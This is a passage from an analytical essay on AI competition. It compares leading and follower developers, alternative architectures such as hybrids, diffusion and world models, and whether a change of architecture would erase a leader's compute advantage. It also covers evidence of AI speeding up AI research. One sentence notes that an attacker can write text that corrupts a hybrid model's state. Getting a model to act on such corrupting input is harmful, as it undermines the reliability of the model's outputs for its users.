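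The halving depends on three cases and on which model is chosen as the starting point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, a change too small to settle the matter.

### Changes of leader in the United States

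First place has changed hands several times among American companies since the start of 2025. The table shows some of the changes:

| Date | New leader | Developer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Artificial Analysis |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis |

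The leader sometimes depends on the index. Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.2 first with 51 points, Claude Opus 4.5 second with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro third with 48. Anthropic's position at the end of 2026 is clearer. On December 3, its Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points on a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337.

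As far as outsiders can tell, none of these changes depended on a new architecture. The companies keep most details secret, so one of them could be using an important improvement that nobody else knows about. But they all use similar methods to train transformers to reason, and they overtake one another too often for any of them to have a lasting technical secret.

Anthropic gained more from a change in what customers wanted. Cloutier and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Google competed on mathematics and science tests in early 2025, while Anthropic concentrated on software development. In May it made Claude Code, which writes and edits programs on a user's computer, generally available. When companies began to use AI for long tasks instead of single answers, Anthropic had the model and the surrounding software ready. Its annualized revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since then.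 According to SemiAnalysis, side projects such as web browsing distracted OpenAI.

### What Meta and xAI got for their money

xAI built some of the largest computer clusters in the world, and it came close to first place. Grok 4 was level with OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index in July 2025, until GPT-5 passed both four weeks later. But xAI seems to have used far more compute than its rivals for the same result. Epoch AI's estimates give the training compute in trillions of trillions of operations:

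| Model | Estimated training compute | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 4 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3, early version (February 2025) | 350 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 66 | 150.0 |

The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but even if they were off by a factor of two or three, Grok 4 would still have used more compute than GPT-5 and scored lower. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much compute as R1. The Grok 3 score here is for a version without long reasoning, so much of the difference probably comes from the training method that OpenAI introduced and DeepSeek copied.

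A company can buy chips faster than it can learn to use them. Epoch AI finds that AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, not for training the models they release. Developers run these experiments to learn which data and settings will work in a very large training run. xAI, founded in 2023, had done fewer of them than OpenAI or Google when it began training at this scale.

Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in July 2024, by Raschka's measure, but Meta then fell further behind. Its next generation, Llama 4, disappointed users in April 2025, and Meta reportedly considered abandoning the largest version. It then hired researchers from its rivals at very high salaries and rebuilt its AI group. The new group's Muse Wonder scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026 (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro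 flirts with open weights leadership*).

Money still matters a great deal because it buys compute, which Epoch AI considers the most important factor in who can compete for first place. Epoch doubts that clever methods can make up for having a tenth as much. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were spending heavily too, so Meta and xAI could gain little advantage from spending. Meta struggled partly because it was late to adopt a published method. It launched Llama 4 without a reasoning version, eleven weeks after DeepSeek published a description of how to train one.

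## Possible successors to the transformer and who is working on them

Researchers are working on at least five alternatives to the standard language model. Only hybrids, which keep part of the transformer, have performed nearly as well as the best models across a wide range of tasks. Start-ups and Chinese institutes have made some of the largest investments in the others, but Google also works on most of them.

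| Design | What it changes | Main backers | Do leading laboratories work on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space and hybrid models | A running summary replaces some or all of the attention | Nvidia, AI21 Labs; Moonshot with a related design | Yes, Google |
| Diffusion language models | The model writes many pieces of text at once | Inception | Yes, Google |
| World models | The model predicts how a scene will change | AMI Labs, World Labs | Yes, Google |
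| Learning from experience | The model learns by trial and error, or keeps learning after release | Ineffable Intelligence | Yes, Google |
| Brain-inspired designs | The network copies more features of the brain | Chinese research institutes | Little sign of it in public |

### State-space and hybrid models

A state-space model reads text in order and carries forward a fixed set of numbers, called the state, instead of looking back at every earlier piece. In the simplest version, each new piece of text updates the state like this:

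new state = a × old state + b × new piece

If a is 0.9, stored information keeps 90 percent of its strength with each new piece of text, so about 35 percent is left after ten pieces and almost none after 50. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, changes how fast information fades depending on the text, so the model can keep a person's name while discarding filler words. It does the same amount of computation for each new piece however long the text is, whereas a transformer does more as the text gets longer.

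A state-space layer's fixed-size state loses details, as linear attention's running summary does, so developers mix these layers with ordinary attention. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did this in Jamba, and Nvidia did it in its Nemotron models. *CLASP* (2026), a paper on the security of these hybrids, reports that they match or beat pure transformers on standard tests and cost much less to train and run. Hybrids used to be worse at difficult reasoning, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family has largely overcome this. An attacker can also write text that corrupts a hybrid's state, a weakness that pure transformers don't have.

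Nvidia, which leads in AI chips but trails in language models, builds hybrid models that combine attention with state-space layers. The strongest model with a similar design is Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose linear attention layers are closely related to state-space layers. Google also published hybrid models in 2024. Hybrids work with a leader's existing software and chips, so a leader that switched to them would keep most of its advantage.

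### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model drafts many pieces of text together, instead of choosing one at a time, and then refines them, much as an image generator turns random dots into a picture. Developers train it by hiding random pieces of a text and having it fill them in. To write, it starts with a row of blanks and guesses them all. It keeps the guesses it rates most probable, then uses them as context for guessing the rest. If it settled 16 pieces each round, it would finish a block of 256 pieces in 16 rounds, compared with 256 rounds if it settled one piece at a time. The network inside is usually still a transformer.

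The Californian start-up Inception released the most capable diffusion language model so far, Mercury 3, in October 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it writes 1,068 pieces of text per second and beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on various tests while running four to eight times faster. Those are the leaders' small, fast models rather than their flagships, so Inception is still well behind in capability. But it is improving quickly, and Constantin reports in *Inception's Mercury 3* (2026) that the new model is more than 40 times the size of the company's first and about three times as capable. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5* gave the previous version, from September, a score of 12, just below the median of 13 for similarly priced models, but found it about seven times as fast.

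Google has also been working on text diffusion. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* notes that an earlier demonstration, Gemini Diffusion, roughly matched one of Google's cheapest models. In June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma, which drafts 256 pieces of text at a time. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, say it writes up to four times faster than an ordinary model when one person runs it on a single chip, but they recommend the standard Gemma 4 for anyone who needs the best quality. The speed gain also shrinks in a busy data center, where servers already keep their chips occupied by answering many users at once, and diffusion can even cost more there.

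Diffusion models also take more compute to train. Nie and colleagues estimated in 2025 that one needs about 16 times as much as an ordinary model to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 small models to check this. Their measure is:

compute multiple = compute the diffusion model needs / compute an ordinary model needs for the same accuracy

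With a scoring method like the earlier one, they got a multiple of 17.8. But that method scores a model as if it filled in the blanks in random order, which the model never does in use. When they scored the same models in the order the models actually fill in the blanks, the multiple fell to 12.8.

They then changed the design so that the models wrote text in blocks, one after another, and used separate parts of the network to read finished text and fill in blanks. This cut the multiple to 7.8 for blocks of 32 pieces and 3.0 for blocks of four. The smaller blocks lose much of the speed, because a model with blocks of four can write at most four pieces at once. The largest experiment used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's R1, so the multiple could be quite different for a leading model.

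If these figures hold at larger scale, diffusion is a poor way for a follower with few chips to catch up in capability. A developer with a third of the leader's training compute would fall further behind by choosing a method that needs three times as much, though it might still win customers who care most about speed.

### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, often in response to an action. Yann LeCun has argued for years that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence. In 2025 he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs.

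LeCun's design is called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). During training, the model receives part of a video while the rest is hidden. One network compresses the video into a short list of numbers that captures what matters, and another predicts the numbers for the hidden part. To predict where a falling cup will land, for example, the model needs the cup's path but not every reflection on its surface. A robot can then plan by using the model to predict the results of several actions and choosing the action whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

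*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a robot that used Meta's V-JEPA 2 to move objects it had never seen before on command. V-JEPA 2 is itself built from transformers, so LeCun's approach mainly changes what the network learns to predict. That change could still make a leader's huge collection of text less valuable.

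Investors have put more than $1 billion into AMI Labs, which has no plans yet to earn revenue, and another $1 billion into World Labs, a start-up run by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic scene that an AI agent can explore, but only for a few minutes, and the agent can do little more than walk around and jump. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, compares today's systems to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. World models need far more data, which is harder to find than text. Some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their heads.

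It is not clear that language models lack the world model LeCun wants to add. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Others later trained transformers that gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York, but the models' internal maps contained many impossible routes.

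### Systems that keep learning

A language model's parameters normally stop changing once its developer releases it. The model can use whatever is in the current conversation, but it doesn't permanently learn from it. Continuing the training is risky because new lessons can overwrite old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Google researchers proposed one solution, Titans, at the end of 2024. It adds a small memory network whose parameters keep changing as the model reads, and surprising text changes them most.

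David Silver, who led research on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind until 2026, wants to skip the usual first stage of training on human text, so that an AI system learns everything from its own experience. In April 2026 he raised more than $1 billion for a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product yet.

The best evidence for Silver's approach is still AlphaZero, his 2017 system, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so AlphaZero could play millions of games and get reliable feedback from each one. Feedback from running a company or treating a patient is slower and less reliable.

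The leading laboratories are also preparing for the possibility that current methods will not be enough. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that human-level AI still requires one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer whom Google had paid a large sum to bring back, to study new architectures.

### Brain-inspired designs and China

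Some researchers want to copy the brain more closely than ordinary neural networks do. In a spiking neural network, each artificial neuron sends a short pulse only when its input passes a threshold. Since most of the neurons are inactive at any moment, the right kind of chip could run the network on very little power. Training is difficult because the usual method relies on small adjustments changing the output gradually, but a neuron either sends a pulse or doesn't.

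In 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation introduced SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They performed about as well as comparable open models and processed very long texts much faster. The institute trained them on Chinese chips. It built them by adapting an existing transformer, so SpikingBrain doesn't show that a spiking network can learn as well from scratch.

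*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of Chinese AI research goes beyond language models. The researchers, three of whom work at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, collected public statements by leading Chinese scientists, along with national and local government plans. They also searched for papers on language models and general AI published since 2021, found 78 and reviewed the 63 that were on topic.

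Many of the scientists doubted that language models alone would lead to general AI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute in Beijing, compared China's progress on them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Others wanted to combine language models with robots that learn from their surroundings, or with methods based on the brain. The Beijing city government's 2023 plan covered language models first but also called for "new paths" to general AI, including brain-inspired ones. The next year, a plan from the city's Haidian district supported AI that learns by interacting with its environment.

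Hannas and colleagues conclude that this variety may give China an advantage if language models stall, because American companies have concentrated heavily on them. They compare it to China's early investments in solar panels and electric cars. Electric cars are a better comparison than solar panels, which are a weak one because Chinese companies won that industry with the same technology as everyone else.

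The idea of overtaking the United States comes mostly from Hannas and colleagues, while the scientists they quote talk about the technical limits of language models, such as poor reasoning and a lack of contact with the physical world. Zhu also wants AI with built-in values, which would make the AI easier for the Chinese government to control.

The study shows that Chinese interest in alternatives is real, but not how large it is. It does not compare Chinese and American spending, and Western scientists such as LeCun have raised the same objections. Some of the 24 papers it highlights are about improving language models rather than replacing them. One of the skeptics, Tang Jie, founded Zhipu, which develops language models and so has a large stake in the current approach. The study also appeared in January 2025, just as models trained to reason at length were starting to overcome one of the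 weaknesses it emphasizes.

### Is a shift likely soon?

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for making advanced AI safe assumes that the current approach will continue, for three main reasons. Companies have built data centers and trained a workforce around it, and a different method could not use them as efficiently. As long as the current approach keeps producing better models, unproven research is a slower and riskier investment. DeepMind also knew of no alternative that came close to matching its results. It conceded that the rising cost of training gives companies a reason to look for something cheaper.

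But DeepMind defines the current approach very broadly, to include almost anything that learns or searches using large amounts of data and compute. Its examples of a real departure are programs that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human brains. By that standard, all five designs above would probably count as part of the current approach, so DeepMind could be right and a follower could still overtake the leader with one of them. DeepMind's point about investment also applies mainly to leaders. A follower has less to lose by switching, which is why Brezis and colleagues expected followers to adopt a new method first.

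The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a shift could well come soon. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he responds to people who believe that advanced AI is far off because it will need a new approach. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If a technology has gone t years without a successor, the chance that one arrives within the next s years is:

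chance = s / (t + s)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The formula gives a 50 percent chance of an equally important advance within nine years, and a 25 percent chance within three, since 3 / (9 + 3) = 0.25. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in about five years. He expects a shorter wait because the number of AI researchers has grown fast.

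The formula's only information about AI is a date, and the answer depends heavily on which date one picks. Alexander also lists OpenAI's 2024 reasoning method among the landmark discoveries, and starting from its date gives a 25 percent chance of a comparable advance within about eight months. His estimate is a good reason not to rule out a shift in the next few years, but it is little help in predicting what the shift would be.

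### Would it be sudden?

DeepMind expects AI to improve fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and research. When thousands of people work on a technology, progress comes from many separate improvements. If 20 improvements contributed equally, doubling the gain from one would raise the total by only 5 percent. This is why large jumps have been rare in other technologies. DeepMind acknowledges that a big enough change of approach could break the pattern, and says it would then have to rethink its safety plans.

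The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, is less confident about the pace. It considers a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030. It says the acceleration could come, for example, from AI that speeds up AI research, which could produce a run of new methods without any single breakthrough.

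Alexander expects a new approach to take over at about the point where language models stop improving. Until then, the leading laboratories have little reason to risk switching. If progress did stall, he thinks they would spend a few months trying existing alternatives and then scale up whichever worked. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and the laboratories now have enough compute to scale up a new design much faster. New designs tend to attract customers only once they are slightly better than old ones, so the best available product can improve smoothly even when the underlying technology changes.

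Alexander's view that a shift would do little for followers assumes that the leaders will recognize the right design and move quickly. Google did neither with the transformer, although it had invented it. Alexander also expects a few months of confusion, which is about how far the best Chinese models trail the leaders. A follower that chose the right design at the start of those months could catch up before the leader decided.

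Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a much more abrupt change. He thinks the brain learns through a fairly simple method that nobody has yet figured out. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so he doubts that an AI using the same method would need a giant data center. Language models imitate human writing, so even weak ones were useful, and people had years of warning before stronger ones arrived. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. It might seem unimpressive until researchers found the last missing pieces, and then surpass people soon afterwards.

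If Byrnes is right, a small group with few chips could overtake the leader, and tests of existing products would give almost no warning. The lack of impressive brain-like systems today is only weak evidence against him, because he expects unfinished versions to be unimpressive.

A stronger objection is that a method can need little compute to run but a lot to discover. Developers already use most of their compute for experiments, and the first working version of a brain-like method would probably be far less efficient than the brain. Even if each experiment needed little compute, the leaders could run many more of them than a small group could. They also have the strongest AI systems to help with the search. *Transformer* reports speculation that AI may make the next shift itself. If so, the developer with the best current models would have a good chance of finding the next architecture first.

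## What a leading AI developer keeps when the architecture changes

A leading AI developer would probably keep its largest advantage, compute, through most changes of architecture. Some of its engineers' experience would no longer apply, and its training data might lose much of its value. A follower with a much better method could catch up, but in most cases only until the leader copied the method.

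### When the leader copies the new method

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. The follower then finds a method that gets ten times as much out of each unit. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives each developer's effective compute:

| Stage | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old method | 100 × 1 = 100 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 times |
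| Only the follower has the new method | 100 × 1 = 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 | None |
| Both use the new method | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 times |

The follower catches up with the leader and then falls as far behind as it was before, although both developers now have much better models. It stays level for as long as the leader needs to find out how the method works, adapt its software and train a new model. If these steps take two months, one month and three months, the follower stays level for half a year. A follower that publishes its method loses most of the first two months. Secrecy may not give it much more than half a year, since OpenAI hid how it trained o1 and its rivals still matched the model in four to nine months.

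Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent in January 2025, after DeepSeek came close to the leading American models at a much lower reported cost. Some investors evidently thought that AI companies would need fewer chips. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies would spend any savings on training better models. He gave a simplified example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important programming tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let a developer with $10 million reach 60 percent, matching a rival that spends $100 million without the new method. Once the rival had the same method, it would reach 80 percent.

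Amodei wrote that leading companies often find improvements that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes find ones that double its efficiency, and very occasionally find ones that increase it tenfold. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore need one of the rare tenfold improvements to catch up, and the leader would have to find nothing comparable in the meantime.

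Amodei was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would help his own company. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the limits might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use scarce compute more efficiently. Both arguments could be right. Scarcity may make a follower more likely to find an efficient method, but the leader also benefits if it can copy the result. DeepSeek was also less short of compute than it seemed. Amodei cited reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many.

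Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make the general version of this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Followers can therefore build what only the leader could build before, while the leader uses the same improvement to build something new.

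Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that every developer gets each improvement at the same time, which they acknowledge is unrealistic because the leading companies now publish much less. OpenAI described the architecture and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that methods were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Secrecy usually favors the leader, which makes more of the discoveries, but it would also protect a follower that found something important.

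Developers may also benefit to different degrees from the same method. The example above then becomes:

leader's advantage = compute ratio × leader's gain from the method / follower's gain from the method

- If both gain tenfold, the leader's advantage is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10.
- If the leader gains only threefold because its chips or software suit the method badly, the advantage is 10 × 3 / 10 = 3.
- If the leader gains twentyfold because the method works better at large scale, the advantage is 10 × 20 / 10 = 20.

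### The first year of a new method

Extra money also buys less of an advantage while a method is very new. When OpenAI and others began training models to reason at length in 2024, they spent little on this stage of training. Amodei wrote that raising the spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could temporarily build good reasoning models if each started from a strong ordinary model.

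Suppose the leader can afford to spend $1 billion on a new stage of training and the follower $100 million. At first, nobody knows how to use more than $1 million well, so both spend that amount and get similar results. If the useful amount then grows tenfold every six months, the follower can keep up for a year, until it reaches its limit of $100 million. Six months later, the leader is spending ten times as much as the follower.

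Amodei predicted that the crossover would end quickly. DeepSeek did fall further behind the leader during 2025, but Moonshot narrowed the gap between China and the United States again in 2026. Chinese developers also had growing budgets and kept finding ways to use them more efficiently.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated whether large and small developers benefit equally from better methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier researchers had estimated that new algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together, including the transformer itself,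 made the small models only about eight times as efficient.

They found much of the missing progress by training models of different sizes and comparing the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the kind of recurrent network it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They estimated the transformer's compute advantage at about 77 times at the scale of the largest models of 2017. Even an early version of the transformer would have had an advantage of 352 times at the scale of 2023.

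The second large gain came from a better rule for using compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making the model larger. In 2022, DeepMind found that training text should grow as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale used in 2023, but helped small models much less. They attribute 88 percent of the progress they could explain to the transformer and the new rule together, counting every doubling of efficiency equally.

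If the next architecture behaves the same way, the leader would have a larger lead after copying it than it had before the shift. But the evidence comes mainly from one change of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the models they trained. They also warn that better settings might have made the LSTM more competitive.

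Some improvements that help large models do nothing for small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that methods that depended on scale had no effect on a small model or made it slightly worse, while other methods helped at every size. A lagging developer with few chips could therefore invent an architecture that works very well in large models, test it on a small one and discard it. It could also publish the design without realizing how good it was, and a richer developer could be the first to find out.

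### How much compute an invention takes

A developer needs much less compute to invent most methods than to train a leading model with them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimated the compute needed to invent each one. Half of them would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which a university department could afford.

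Barnett's count treats every improvement as equally important. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone contributed 72 percent of the progress they could explain, so a small group could invent half of the methods on such a list and still miss most of that progress. But Google trained the largest model in its 2017 transformer paper in three and a half days, on a single machine with eight chips. The transformer was already clearly better than its rivals at that size, though most of its advantage appeared later. Google had surely run many failed experiments first, but a well-funded start-up could have afforded those too.

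Barnett found that, among new methods that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. If this continues, small groups will still be able to invent new methods, but fewer of those that need large-scale testing.

### Methods that need little compute or different chips

The leader's extra compute would help much less if a new method stopped improving beyond a certain size, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times as much compute can hardly do better today. If ten units of compute were enough to train the best possible model, a leader with 100 units and a follower with ten would have equally good models.

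Even then, the leader could run ten times as many copies, or run each copy faster. This would make little difference for a product such as a digit reader, but it would be a large advantage for an AI system that did research or looked for security flaws. A new method that needs little compute would therefore erase the leader's advantage in model quality, but not in how much work its models could do.

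A method that needed different chips could erode more of the leader's advantage. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software researchers already have, not because it is better. Researchers had worked out the main ideas behind today's neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but computers ran the networks slowly. The networks became practical only when researchers began using graphics chips, which were designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, other researchers trained a network of the same size on a handful of machines with graphics chips.

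Today's AI chips are very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. A rival design that relies on other operations has to compete on hardware built for the transformer. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a design for recognizing images that existing chips handled badly. If her argument is right, the next successful architecture will probably run well on the chips the leaders already own. Hybrids and text diffusion models, the designs that have come closest to matching ordinary language models, both run well on these chips.

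If an unusual design won anyway, the leader's stock of chips would lose value. Suppose the leader's 100 units ran the new design at a fifth of their normal efficiency, while the follower's ten units suited it perfectly. Even after copying the method, the leader would have only twice the follower's effective compute, instead of ten times. Custom chips could make this worse. Pilz and colleagues note that Google, Meta and Amazon develop their own, which gives them cheaper compute as long as the chips match the models they want to train.

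The follower would still need suitable chips. A new chip usually takes two or three years to develop, and the leader could outbid the follower for it. A follower would gain most from an architecture that ran well on chips it already had or could easily make. China, for example, can make older chips in large numbers but struggles to make the most advanced ones. An architecture that ran as well on the older chips would greatly weaken American export controls.

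### Money, customers, staff and data

A leading developer can easily carry its money and customers over to a new architecture. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. That revenue pays for more compute, whichever architecture runs on it. Customers send a model text and get text or software back, so a company can replace the transformer behind its service without asking them to change much.

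Pilz and colleagues add that a leader that builds its models into products people already use can keep its customers even after those models stop being the best. Google, for example, has built its models into its search engine and office software. Customers who only pay for a model by the word could leave more easily, because a rival's model can often replace it within days.

The leader's experience is more vulnerable to a change of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers took years to learn how best to scale up transformers, and that another architecture might require a similar effort. DeepMind corrected OpenAI's rule about model size and training text five years after Google published the transformer. Everyone would have to learn such rules again for a new design. The leader's engineers would still know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and the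 leader could run more experiments to find the new rules. But a follower that had started working on the design a year or two earlier might already know them.

A leader's collection of text would be worth less if models could learn from much less of it. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) first described the access and performance effects of needing less data. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), but those with the most data can also go further than before (the performance effect). The performance effect protects the leader only if the new method uses the same kind of data. A model that learned from video or from a robot's experience would gain little from an enormous library of text. Google would lose less than most of its rivals from a shift to video because it owns YouTube.

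### AI systems that do research

The leaders' newest advantage is AI that helps build better AI. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, staff numbers and compute.

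METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

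METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Colleagues at METR had already disagreed about a related estimate by Kwa (2026) that AI had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Kwa inferred this from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

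Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. When researchers can produce more ideas and code, their employer has a good reason to buy more compute for testing them, and METR's estimate leaves out the effect of this extra compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

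Here labor includes work by both people and AI. Doubling labor alone makes research about 46 percent faster, while doubling both labor and compute makes it twice as fast.

As a rough estimate from the same formula, a follower with as much labor as the leader but a tenth of the research compute would make progress 0.1^0.45, or about 0.35, times as fast, and would need about 6.6 times as much labor to keep up. It could not easily get that labor from AI, because AI agents need compute too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organization gets 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every eight hours of human work. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth of AI per day at the prices customers pay. At that rate, a hundred researchers would use $175 million worth in a year of 250 working days,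 although running its own models costs OpenAI less than that.

A follower can also use AI for research, including models it buys from the leader, so the leader's exclusive advantage is the difference between its unreleased models and the best ones available to others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or other companies might have prepared their models more specifically for the tests. Either way, nobody has shown how much faster Anthropic is accelerating than its followers.

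Followers could also speed up by learning what the leader knows. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published assessment to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about the value of that information, a leak would erase part of its lead. A new architecture could make the information obsolete.

### A faster pace at OpenAI

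OpenAI has seen a similar acceleration in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to have a common measure of progress for safety standards, and accepted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

The measure is log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting. For each piece of a text, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Then:

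log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. A perfect model would score 0, and one that always gave the correct piece of code a probability of 50 percent would score 0.69. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics.

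*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity scores of OpenAI's models. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent pace, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

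The cause of the acceleration is unclear from the scores. OpenAI may have used more compute, better data, many small improvements or a new architecture that it has kept secret. If it has a new architecture, the leader has already made the next shift, and followers are competing with a design they have never seen. Pachocki also writes in the post that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in this stage of training, comparable to the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027.

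### Who is likelier to find the next design?

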